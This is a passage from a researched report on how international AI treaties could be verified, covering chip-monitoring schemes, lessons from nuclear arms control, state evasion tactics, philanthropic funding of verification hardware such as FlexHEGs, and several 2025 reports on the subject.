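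Shavit also estimated how many inspections it would take to monitor the whole world. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year to catch a run of this size. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the number of chips, so Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 figure of 20.2 million chips would double it, even if the chips were no faster. Catching smaller runs also takes more inspections. Among ten million H100s, finding a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 77,000 inspections a year, while finding one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take 2.4 million.

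The main unsolved problem was the transcript test. Shavit adapted it from a method for proving who had trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool that method. A state breaking a treaty would be harder to catch than a model thief, because it would know the real transcript and might spend more on a convincing forgery than the training run had cost. Shavit suggested having developers commit to their data and settings before training, with the chips recording a hash of them. He conceded that this might not work for some forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and produces data as it goes. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, so this limitation matters more.

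The scheme would also miss some chips. Owners already had hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features. Inspectors had no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need exemptions. The scheme could therefore show only that no forbidden training run had taken place on the chips that owners let inspectors monitor.

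*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop organized by OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, raises the broader objection that controls on hardware are probably insufficient to prevent misuse. It cites better algorithms, openly available models and the further training of existing ones. Shavit accepted much of this, acknowledging that once someone had trained a dangerous model, others could copy it undetected and run it on consumer hardware. He aimed to control the creation of the largest models, and he thought policing every later use would require unacceptable surveillance of personal computers.

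### Lessons from nuclear arms control

A technical design is of little use if states refuse the inspections it needs. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023), then at Stanford University, compared three kinds of nuclear agreement to see what inspections states had accepted before.

Under nonproliferation treaties, states declare their nuclear material and international inspectors measure it, while intelligence agencies pass on tips about secret sites. The United States and the Soviet Union checked some arms limits with satellites alone, and others with satellites, declarations and mutual inspections. To check compliance with nuclear test bans, an international network of 300 stations listens for explosions and samples the air for particles.

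The strongest widely used system of each kind had no known major failures and had caught every known attempt at a serious violation. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since there were only a few such attempts and undiscovered violations wouldn't appear in the record. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. The IAEA's earlier inspections concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments then gave the inspectors much stronger powers. A state that left a data centre off its list would exploit the same weakness.

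Baker expected states to object to AI inspections because of secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent. He argued that two kinds of preparation could reduce these problems to levels that states had managed in the nuclear case. Researchers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly later. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones.

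Baker's optimism depended on both preparations. He also acknowledged that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority and might therefore not accept verification as costly as they had for nuclear weapons. He relied on Shavit's research for evidence that checks on chips could be private and efficient. Shavit cited Baker for the idea that governments could monitor chip factories much as they monitor nuclear fuel production. Neither paper reported a test of the proposed system.

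According to the references in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance also used the nuclear comparison, in a 2024 analysis that matched the IAEA's verification tools to AI one by one.

### Ten methods

Shavit's scheme needs new hardware and the cooperation of chip owners. In 2024, Akash Wasil and three colleagues looked for methods that a state could use whether or not it had either. Wasil was at Georgetown University and, like two of his co-authors, in the ERA AI Fellowship at Cambridge, a programme for people starting in the field. The fourth author, Peter Barnett, was independent. The four reviewed earlier research and talked informally to experts, and did not claim that their list of methods was complete.

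| Kind | Method | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Looking for the buildings, cooling equipment and heat of hidden data centres |
| National technical means | Whistleblowers | Encouraging insiders to report violations |
| National technical means | Energy monitoring | Looking for electricity use that suggests large numbers of chips |
| National technical means | Customs data analysis | Following shipments of chips and raw materials |
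| National technical means | Financial intelligence | Looking for large or unusual purchases |
| Access-dependent | Data centre inspections | Checking the size of a site and whether its hardware follows the rules |
| Access-dependent | Chip factory inspections | Checking how many chips a factory makes and whether they have the required features |
| Access-dependent | AI developer inspections | Interviewing staff and examining documents, training transcripts and possibly code |
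| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Having chips report where they are |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip-based reporting | Having chips send an alert when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose |

Most of the national technical means have close parallels in other fields. Economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to check whether that growth was exaggerated. Wasil and colleagues suggested that a site's energy use could similarly give a rough estimate of how much computing it had done, though perhaps one accurate enough only to find large violations. In the United States, three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch and shared awards of $83 million.

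For each method, Wasil and colleagues also considered how a state could evade it. The state might put a data centre underground, release its heat into a lake or the sea, or place it inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use. It could make its own chips to avoid customs checks and buy equipment through shell companies. Whistleblowing would be especially difficult in a country that could stop its citizens from contacting foreigners. Wasil and colleagues proposed regular interviews with employees as a remedy, an idea they credited to Baker. But these interviews need the state's permission, so another country could no longer use the method on its own.

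Wasil and colleagues expected the methods to compensate for each other's weaknesses. This works best for finding hidden data centres, where a site that satellites miss may still appear in customs records. The methods overlap less when checking what a known data centre has done. Wasil and colleagues noted that inspectors there would probably need chips that log their own activity, which would again require hardware like Shavit's.

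### What the institutional proposals said about checking

The institutional proposals were much clearer about who might check compliance than about how to check a training run. Ho and colleagues left open whether their Governance Organization would monitor anyone. They suggested that automated monitoring might allow close inspection of large training runs without exposing secrets, but did not describe a system that could do this. They cited Shavit and a forthcoming paper on computing power for the claim that overseers could detect large runs in data centres.

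Trager and colleagues were specific about auditing a country's regulator. They also wrote that regulators would be able to check whether a project had run on the hardware its developer had declared, citing Shavit in a footnote. In another footnote, on protecting secrets, they cited the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues and Baker's study. Both institutional proposals thus relied on Shavit for the technical part of verification, although he had presented his paper as an outline with important problems still to solve.

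The technical papers, by contrast, gave little detail about institutions. Shavit mentioned a consortium of governments but said little about how it would make decisions or respond to a breach. Wasil and colleagues left institutional design and enforcement to future research.

MIRI later combined the two subjects in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets numerical limits on training and has inspectors check training code against a list of approved techniques. Numerical limits leave the parties less room to argue about what a rule means, and the draft cites a precedent for them, the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

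### New groups take up the subject

FHI, which GovAI had left in 2021, closed in April 2024 after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising for several years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, with Trager among its leaders, became the university's main centre for research on verification. The 2023 IAIO report did not list the initiative among its authors' employers, but by 2025 the initiative was leading the report by Harack and colleagues.

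MIRI had spent about two decades on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now wanted governments to agree to halt the development of AI more capable than humans, which would depend heavily on verification. MIRI formed its Technical Governance Team that year and published Scher and Thiergart's report in November. Barnett, who had worked on the paper on ten methods as an independent researcher, joined the team.

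In 2023, a team at the research organization Rethink Priorities adopted the name Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). RAND, under Matheny, built up a centre for technology and security policy in the same period. In January 2024, researchers from both groups published reports on hardware-enabled mechanisms. Onni Aarne of IAPS co-wrote one for the Center for a New American Security on secure chips, and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND wrote one on chip features that could support American export controls.

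RAND was soon also working directly on international agreements. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues wrote that a detailed RAND study of verification methods was forthcoming, and mentioned a forthcoming report by Baker. The RAND report appeared in 2025, with Baker and Kulp as its first two authors.

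## 2023 to 2025: who paid, and what the funders asked for

From 2023 to 2025, philanthropists mostly gave money to organizations and let the staff decide how much to spend on verification. Late in 2024, a few donors also began to pay for devices, describing the hardware they wanted and inviting engineers to build it. This gave the donors much more say over the work.

### Support for research groups

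Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was again the largest donor. It has recommended more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, according to Longterm Wiki, in fields that include malaria and farm animal welfare. In 2025 it gave about $400 million to AI safety, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, gave about $60 million.

The table shows documented grants to five groups in the field.

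| Recipient | Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2023 to May 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $32,000,000 in six gifts | For RAND's president to allocate |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | About $1,000,000 | General support |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $11,510,081 over two years | General support |
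| GovAI | 2023 to February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $9,495,207 in five grants | General support |
| GovAI | February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $441,613 | Building up the field |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | March 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $5,423,018 over four years | A technical governance programme |
| Safe AI Forum | No date given | Open Philanthropy | $1,167,513 in two grants | Work on AI policy |
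| Safe AI Forum | 2025 | Packard Foundation | $300,000 | International Dialogues on AI Safety |

Open Philanthropy gave about $60 million of the $61 million in the table. Most of the figures come from its own records and those of Good Ventures, so the table probably overstates how much these groups depended on Open Philanthropy. The sums cover all of the groups' work, and nobody has published the share that went to verification.

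RAND received the most, in gifts that its president, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. He used the earliest, $5.5 million, for a research fund and a training programme in technology policy, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, partly for a new centre on China. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* record gifts of $2.5 million each, made in April 2024 and May 2025. Open Philanthropy also reported an undated gift of $5 million, which may be support that it gave in July 2024.

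The remaining $6 million, from August 2024, is the most clearly connected with verification. Matheny gave it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024). The centre also received about $1 million in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* lists that grant under the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes grant rounds for Tallinn and a few other donors. None of the stated purposes of these gifts mentions verification or international agreements, so RAND's management decided whether to study them.

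IAPS received the largest single grant. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* describes it as a think tank that works on compute governance and international governance, among other subjects. Open Philanthropy also supported it in April 2024, but the 2025 notice doesn't give the amount. Three months before that, Rethink Priorities received $2.1 million for IAPS and five other programmes, including one on animal welfare. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* doesn't show how Rethink Priorities divided the money.

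Open Philanthropy gave GovAI about $3 million before 2023 and more than three times as much from 2023 to February 2025. Nearly all of the later money was general support, unlike most of the earlier money.

The Oxford grant had a narrower purpose than most. According to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025), it pays for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics who do technical analysis useful for governing AI. Verification fits that description, but so do model testing and the security of model weights. The grant runs for four years from March 2025, so most of it was for work after 2025. Open Philanthropy gave another $35,000 for the Oxford initiative's research through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university groups.

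The Safe AI Forum brings scientists from different countries together to discuss the dangers of AI. Open Philanthropy described its two grants to the forum as support for work on AI policy. The Packard Foundation paid for the dialogues themselves (*SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*).

None of these records includes a grant to MIRI or a budget for its Technical Governance Team, which is a significant gap given how much that team published.

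### International governance in Coefficient Giving's call

Coefficient Giving chose some organizations to fund itself and also invited applications for work on AI governance. The call was open by May 2025 and closed in January 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* lists six subject areas: technical governance, government policy, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. For international governance, Coefficient Giving wanted people to develop and test "paths to effective, broad, and multilateral AI governance" and to improve cooperation between the most important states.

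The description of that area doesn't mention verification. An applicant who wanted to study how inspectors could check a data centre might have applied under international governance or under technical governance, which included compute governance and ways for developers to be transparent without revealing private information. Applicants could choose more than one area, but the two descriptions treated negotiation and technology separately, much as the papers of 2023 and 2024 had.

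The terms favoured established groups. Coefficient Giving had a higher standard for general support than for projects, and expected recipients of general support to continue the kind of work they had already done well. It preferred researchers at think tanks or universities, and discouraged proposals for new organizations with several aims. A first grant was usually between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years. A small new team could still apply for funding for a focused project, but would have found it harder to get general support, which would have let it choose its own questions.

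Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Governance Workshop* (2025) records a small grant known to have come from a call of this kind, $56,915 for a meeting on technical governance at a machine learning conference in Vancouver. When the call closed, Coefficient Giving said its staff would spend more time finding important gaps themselves.

Open Philanthropy also funded organizations that specialized in international cooperation. In April 2024 it gave the Simon Institute in Geneva $1,461,194 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance — General Support*. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation — Global AI Risks Initiative* lists $300,000 for a Canadian project in July 2024. Together these grants total less than donors promised for FlexHEG hardware at the end of that year.

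### The FlexHEG round

In the second half of 2024, SFF ran a grant round solely for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The donors were Tallinn, the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

In *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund told applicants that the donors wanted chips that could check their own compliance with agreed rules without revealing private data. The donors also wanted several parties to be able to change the rules together, and all of those parties to have good reason to believe that nobody could break the rules.

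SFF wanted convincing prototypes within 12 months. It measured progress in technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale of how close a technology is to practical use. Most components were at levels 2 to 4, which range from an idea on paper to a test in a laboratory. The donors hoped to see them reach levels 6 to 7, at which a prototype works in realistic conditions, and offered extra money for finishing early.

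Applicants had to state what would count as success and when they would deliver it. By default, they also had to release their designs and software for anyone to use, although SFF allowed exceptions for parts whose protection depended on secrecy. Openness mattered to the round's purpose because a state would have little reason to trust a rival's device that it couldn't examine.

In its call, SFF argued that checks on the chip itself would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking or human inspectors. Shavit's scheme had depended on registries and inspectors. SFF invited critics to challenge the assumptions behind FlexHEG. But it would not fund anything unrelated to hardware-enabled governance, so someone who wanted to improve inspections instead needed another funder.

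SFF thought the devices could deter even a state without being unbreakable, if attacks were expensive and often failed. For example, if attacking a chip cost $10,000 and half the attempts ruined the chip, a state that needed 10,000 unlocked chips would have to attack 20,000, spending $200 million and losing 10,000 chips. This reasoning only works if the state has to break every chip it wants to use.

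The eligibility rules fitted poorly with the aim of a device that rivals could trust. Companies and individuals could apply only from the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia, which ruled out Chinese hardware companies. Charities elsewhere could apply, though SFF might impose stricter conditions because of American charity law.

#### How SFF chose the grants

SFF appointed four "recommenders" to assess the applications. Two of them, Matthew "Vaniver" Gray and Richard Mallah, agreed to be named, and the other two remained anonymous.

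For each application, a recommender estimated how much good additional money would do at different levels of funding. A recommender might consider the first $200,000 for a laboratory very valuable because it would pay for a prototype, but the next $200,000 much less so. The recommenders discussed their estimates and revised them. The donors estimated the value of relying on each recommender. SFF's software used these figures to simulate many ways of delegating the donors' money, and the donors could then adjust the results.

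SFF calls this the S-Process. Unlike an ordinary committee vote, it tends to favour projects that at least one recommender is enthusiastic about, even if the others are not. That suits an untested field in which experts disagree about what will work. It also means a grant doesn't necessarily show that the recommenders agreed, although none of them publicly opposed any grant in this round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced these recommendations, some of which might still have fallen through for practical reasons.

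| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
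| Oregon State University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,699,000** | **$1,000,000** | **$400,000** | **$4,099,000** |

Three companies (Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec) received $3,032,000, or 74 per cent of the total. Universities received $1,016,000, or about 25 per cent. The remaining 1 per cent went to Mila and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Earendil received more for its two projects than Amodo Design did, and these two companies received 63 per cent of the round.

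Tallinn's $2.7 million went only to companies, and FLI's $1 million only to universities and nonprofits. Borgeson contributed to every grant, but 83 per cent of his money went to companies. SFF didn't explain the division. It may have had more to do with law than with the donors' views of the projects, because an American charity such as FLI can usually give money to another charity more easily than to a company. Each of the larger grants depended mainly on one donor, and Tallinn provided about nine-tenths of the money that went to companies.

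SFF recorded every grant as general support, and Earendil's as general support for a named project. SFF had told applicants to specify a product and a delivery date, so the label doesn't mean that recipients could do as they liked. Because the label is so general, readers can't tell from the announcement whether any of the money went to critics of the design.

The round exceeded the $1 million to $4 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had estimated. SFF's main round in 2024 came to $19.86 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, so the donors put about a fifth as much into this one type of device as into all the causes in the main round.

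### Longview's call for devices

In 2025, Longview Philanthropy asked for proposals on a wider range of hardware. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* divides the work into five areas. Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million, and set a deadline of 6 June 2025.

| Area | What Longview wanted |
|---|---|
| Designs and prototypes | Devices that check where chips are, control how people use them or limit the data that leaves them |
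| Enclosures | Tamper-resistant cases that fit existing chips |
| Adversarial testing | Attempts to break both new devices and the security features that chips already have |
| A FlexHEG organization | A full-time team that would produce working FlexHEGs in two to three years |
| Building the field | Workshops and conferences for people from fields that rarely meet |

The FlexHEG organization alone might have received $2 million to $10 million, the same range as for the whole call, so a large grant to it could have left little for the other four areas. The call doesn't show how much Longview eventually paid, or to whom.

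#### Four preferred devices

Longview described its top priorities in unusual detail. One was a system that checks a chip's location with timed signals. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres from the sender. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without the chip's secret key.

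A prototype already existed, but it relied on the general-purpose processor in the chip's own server, which the owner controls. Longview wanted the AI chip to sign the reply itself, or another fix for this weakness. It considered an accuracy of roughly 100 to 500 kilometres sufficient. That is often enough to show which country a chip is in, which is what an export control officer needs to know, but an inspector checking a list of declared data centres would usually need to know which building it is in.

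Longview also wanted prototypes of offline licensing, in which a chip slows down or loses some functions unless its owner has a valid licence. Offline licensing combined with location checks could stop chips from working properly in countries to which the United States restricts exports.

The third device was a limit on the speed of outgoing data, to prevent the theft of model weights. A large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need almost six days to copy 500 gigabytes, which gives the owner time to notice. Software can already do this, but Longview wanted a version that would withstand a foreign government or a dishonest employee.

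Sensors could measure a chip's power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions to estimate how much work it was doing, and might show whether it was training a model or running a finished one. The sensors could be separate devices, so inspectors would not have to rely entirely on data from the chip itself.

Workload attestation, the goal of much of the research on treaties, was not among these priorities. Longview was willing to consider proposals for it, and the FlexHEG organization might have worked on it too. But the call put more emphasis on proving a chip's location than on proving what it had computed.

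#### Existing chips and cautious cheats

All proposals had to work with current hardware, specifically Nvidia's leading chips. Longview preferred devices that would be ready to deploy within one to five years, ideally by updating firmware or adding parts to existing chips. It expected AI to advance so quickly that a solution requiring a new generation of chips might arrive too late.

This preference has a clear advantage, since a device that works only on future chips would not cover those already in data centres. But a treaty would also have to cover chips from other manufacturers, including Chinese ones. A device that depends on the details of an Nvidia chip might need an expensive redesign to work with those, and the other side would have to cooperate.

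Longview also specified which adversaries it was concerned with, using three categories from the 2024 report on secure chips that Aarne co-wrote. Minimal adversaries, such as ordinary companies, don't try to break the rules. Covert adversaries do, but worry about being caught. Overt adversaries, such as openly hostile states, don't much care whether they are caught. Longview thought special hardware was unnecessary for checking minimal adversaries and probably couldn't stop overt ones. It therefore concentrated on covert adversaries, whom even an imperfect device could deter if tampering left traces or often failed.

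States can belong to either of the last two categories. A state that wants to keep the benefits of an agreement has reason to fear detection. If it decides it can win a race by cheating, it may stop caring about being caught, and then the device can at best warn the other side. Longview suggested supporting the hardware with inspections, cameras and diplomatic penalties, whereas SFF hoped FlexHEGs would make inspectors unnecessary. Longview's position seems more realistic, because someone has to notice a broken seal for it to be useful.

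#### Three purposes for the same hardware

Longview gave three reasons for wanting these devices: to enforce American export controls, to protect model weights from theft and to verify international agreements. A tamper-resistant enclosure could help with all three. Serving several purposes also widened the market. AI companies already wanted better security and chip exporters already had to comply with export controls, but no government needed equipment to verify a treaty because no such treaty existed.

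A treaty, unlike an export control, needs the other side's consent, and China would be unlikely to accept a device that let an American official switch off its chips. It might also suspect that the manufacturer had built a backdoor, a hidden means of access, into the chip. Longview recognized that backdoors could be a serious barrier to trust, but offered to fund only surveys and position papers about them. It was also willing to fund devices that served only one government, whereas SFF had required joint control by several parties.

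### Four mechanisms and ways to defeat them

Longview cited *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which explains several of these devices and their weaknesses. The paper draws on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It covers four mechanisms: records of what chips compute, limits on how many chips work together, location checks and offline licences. The researchers did not build or test any of them.

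The records would come from a meter on each chip that counts its operations, and remote attestation would show that the count came from that chip. Chips already contain similar counters, but users can reset them. Inspectors might also recognize training from its pattern of activity, because thousands of chips run steadily near top speed and exchange data in characteristic ways. A developer could disguise this pattern with useless calculations or spread the work over several data centres.

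A licence could expire after a fixed amount of computation. If a licence allowed 10²¹ operations, an H100 at 40 per cent of its top speed would use it up in about 29 days, and a training run of 10²⁵ operations would need 10,000 licences. The issuer would learn roughly how much computing each owner could do. An owner might save up licences and keep computing after the issuer refused new ones, so O'Gara and colleagues suggested adding a secure clock to invalidate old licences. The chip would also need a counter that could never go backwards, even if someone cut the power at a chosen moment.

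The limits on groups of chips rely on the very fast connections that training a frontier model requires. In one version, the manufacturer assembles a fixed set of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything else. In another, each chip checks the identity of the chips it communicates with and accepts no more than a permitted number, which a regulator could change. Fixed sets are simpler, but chips in large clusters often fail, and it is hard to replace them without also creating a way to add unauthorized ones.

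An attacker could try to join several permitted groups of chips into a larger one. Each group would train on different data, and a few compromised chips would carry the combined results between them. The argument that a state would find it too expensive to defeat the hardware assumed attacks on tens of thousands of chips, so it is weaker if the attacker has to break only a few. Better methods for training over slow connections would cause a similar problem without any tampering. O'Gara and colleagues expected these methods to undermine limits on groups and records of workloads more than location checks and licences.

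Tampering threatens all four mechanisms. Existing secure processors were not designed to withstand an owner with unlimited, unsupervised access. O'Gara and colleagues discussed enclosures that erase their secret keys when sensors detect a break-in, and others that generate a key from tiny irregularities in their own material, so that opening them changes the key. Destroying a chip's ability to compute is harder than erasing data, but some researchers have proposed doing so by blowing internal fuses or igniting a thin reactive layer on the chip.

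The paper also discusses abuse by governments. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency promoted the Clipper chip, which gave officials a way to listen to encrypted calls. Concerns about privacy and security flaws kept it from widespread use. O'Gara and colleagues thought AI hardware might meet the same resistance. They suggested monitoring only the most powerful chips and requiring several countries to approve any change to the rules. They also warned that even the fear of leaks could make an AI race worse, since developers might hurry to use their discoveries before rivals learned of them.

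They also thought the hardware could reduce conflict over exports. If the United States could reliably tell where chips were and how people used them, it might need fewer restrictions on sales. They cautioned that the United States would have to be extremely confident before relaxing existing controls, and thought the hardware was more likely to keep controls from spreading to more countries.

### Funders and researchers in the same circle

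Four of the paper's ten authors worked for organizations that had given or received money in the FlexHEG round. James Petrie was at FLI, one of the donors. Will Hodgkins was at the Center for AI Safety, Vincent Immler was at Oregon State University, and Gabriel Kulp was at both Oregon State and RAND. FLI had provided $254,000 of the $271,000 that Oregon State received. None of this shows that Petrie influenced the grant or that the grant paid for the paper. Kulp stated that his views were not those of RAND or its funders.

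Such closeness is reasonable in a young field, because few people understand both AI chips and arms control, and a funder that avoided all of them would probably write a poor call for proposals. Longview could name the remaining flaws in the location prototype partly because it was in contact with the developers, and it offered to introduce applicants to them. Close contact can also bring in new people. Five of the paper's authors worked at universities in the United States, Singapore and the Netherlands that had no part in the FlexHEG round, and they had the expertise the field most lacked.

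The risk is that the same small group decides what the problem is, recommends research on it and receives the money. O'Gara and colleagues called for more work on hardware, Longview cited them when it offered to fund that work, and people who doubted the approach had less to gain from applying. SFF kept two recommenders anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether they had ties to the applicants. It did publish every donor's contribution to every grant, which is more than many foundations do.

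Close ties between funders and developers matter less for a finished device than for the decision to build it. Independent teams can test the device, but there is no comparable test of whether the money should have gone to inspections instead. If a team can open an enclosure without leaving a trace, the design has failed, whoever paid for it. SFF's rule on publishing designs makes such tests easier. Longview also planned to fund them, but required the testers of new devices to work closely with the developers. That would help the testers find flaws quickly, though rival governments would probably want further tests by people they chose.

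Relying on one donor is also risky because that donor may leave. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $1,866,559 as an "exit grant", enough for about a year's operations. Coefficient Giving itself argues that policy groups benefit from a range of funders, and reports that many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source.

Having more donors doesn't always make an organization more independent, because one donor may have funded another. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned a team to work on verifying AI developers' safety claims. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, SFF and CSET. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had also funded CSET's launch.

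## 2025: four long reports by overlapping authors

In June and July 2025, researchers released four long reports on verifying AI agreements. Three are the MIRI, Oxford and RAND reports that Cankaya and colleagues later named as the field's major works. The fourth is the three-part report on FlexHEGs that ARIA commissioned. MIRI had already put its report, by Scher and Thiergart, on its website in November 2024.

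The four reports address different questions. Scher and Thiergart asked how the United States and China could check an agreement that both wanted. The FlexHEG authors started with a device and asked which agreements it could support. Harack and colleagues listed possible agreements and asked which ones states could verify. Baker and colleagues asked how to combine methods so that the failure of one would not ruin the whole system.

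### What kind of cheating the reports expected

Scher and Thiergart imagined governments as determined to reach an agreement as the United States was to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even so, they thought a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They therefore wanted checks that would make violations many times harder, for example by slowing a forbidden training run by a factor of more than 100.

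Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same number of chips can produce a much more capable model.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to cover that secret work in detail.

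Scattered training and better algorithms increase the number of places inspectors have to watch, and secret uses limit what they may see there. Harack and colleagues reasoned that a scheme that could handle all three problems would also work in easier conditions.

Baker and colleagues set a narrower scope, considering only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, because checking smaller ones would mean monitoring small clusters and even consumer hardware. They acknowledged that a frontier model might be dangerous even when it runs on far fewer chips.

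### How far inspectors can replace technology

Scher and Thiergart worked through three examples of what an agreement might require states to show: where their AI chips are, that known chips aren't taking part in a large training run, and that the results of a model's tests are genuine. They chose these examples to illustrate the range of available methods, without claiming they were the best goals for a treaty. They left more ambitious goals, including a global pause, for later work.

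Inspections could be the main way to locate chips. States would declare their data centres, and inspectors would count the chips and check the identity of a random sample. Cameras and guarded exits would stop anyone from moving chips out between visits. The alternative is a chip that reports its own location. Scher and Thiergart thought this was at least two years away because current chips probably can't protect their secret keys from a state.

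Access also makes it much easier to rule out a large training run. Inspectors could require a data centre to split its chips into pods of, say, 128, much like the fixed sets that O'Gara and colleagues described. The connections between pods could carry a finished model's text output but would be too slow for the gradients, or corrections to the model, that chips must exchange during training. Existing network equipment could impose the limit, and inspectors could confirm it without seeing any code. But the limit might also prevent the chips from serving images or video.

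Where chips need fast connections, inspectors would have to look at the code, at least briefly. They could read it while instruments recorded the chips' power use, and afterwards check only that the power use still matched the recording. Without that recording, a state could disguise its training. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, chips work at 40 per cent of their capacity during training and 20 per cent when running a finished model. A state could slow its training to 20 per cent so that it looked like running a finished model, though the training would take twice as long. Inspectors who had read the code might have to live on site for a time with little contact with home. States would find this access much harder to grant than a count of chips.

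Physical access helps least with model tests. Scher and Thiergart suggested running the tests under confidential computing, but doubted that existing chips would withstand an attack by a leading state. They also warned that the tests were immature, so even a genuine result might not show whether a model was dangerous.

They rated the feasibility of dozens of methods and estimated how long each would take to design and introduce. A "high" rating means that they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. These are some of the estimates:

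| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspection and monitoring of chip factories | High | Under 1 year |
| Guarded entrances and exits at data centres | High | Under 2 years |
| Matching power use to a recorded baseline | High | Under 2 years |
| Sensors for chip activity | High | 1 to 3 years |
| Location checks with timed signals | High | 2 to 4 years |
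| Tamper-proof chips | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| FlexHEG, main design | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

The methods that rely mainly on access come first, which supports the claim that access can make up for immature technology. But all the estimates assume strong political will, which Scher and Thiergart called a very optimistic starting point. They put the figures together quickly and had low confidence in most of them.

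### The FlexHEG and two kinds of agreement

A FlexHEG is meant to produce the same evidence with far less intrusion. Petrie and colleagues put one or more AI chips, their memory and a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chips and everything outside. It can read all the data and instructions going in or out, and it can encrypt and sign data. Guarantee processors can also exchange signed messages to combine records from thousands of chips into a single claim about a training run, which an outsider could check without seeing the model.

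*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the report, lists what the guarantee processor needs. It must be fast enough to carry out the checks and have a reliable clock for rules that depend on time. It also needs its own protection in case an attacker gets through the enclosure. If the processor's design is public, inspectors can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

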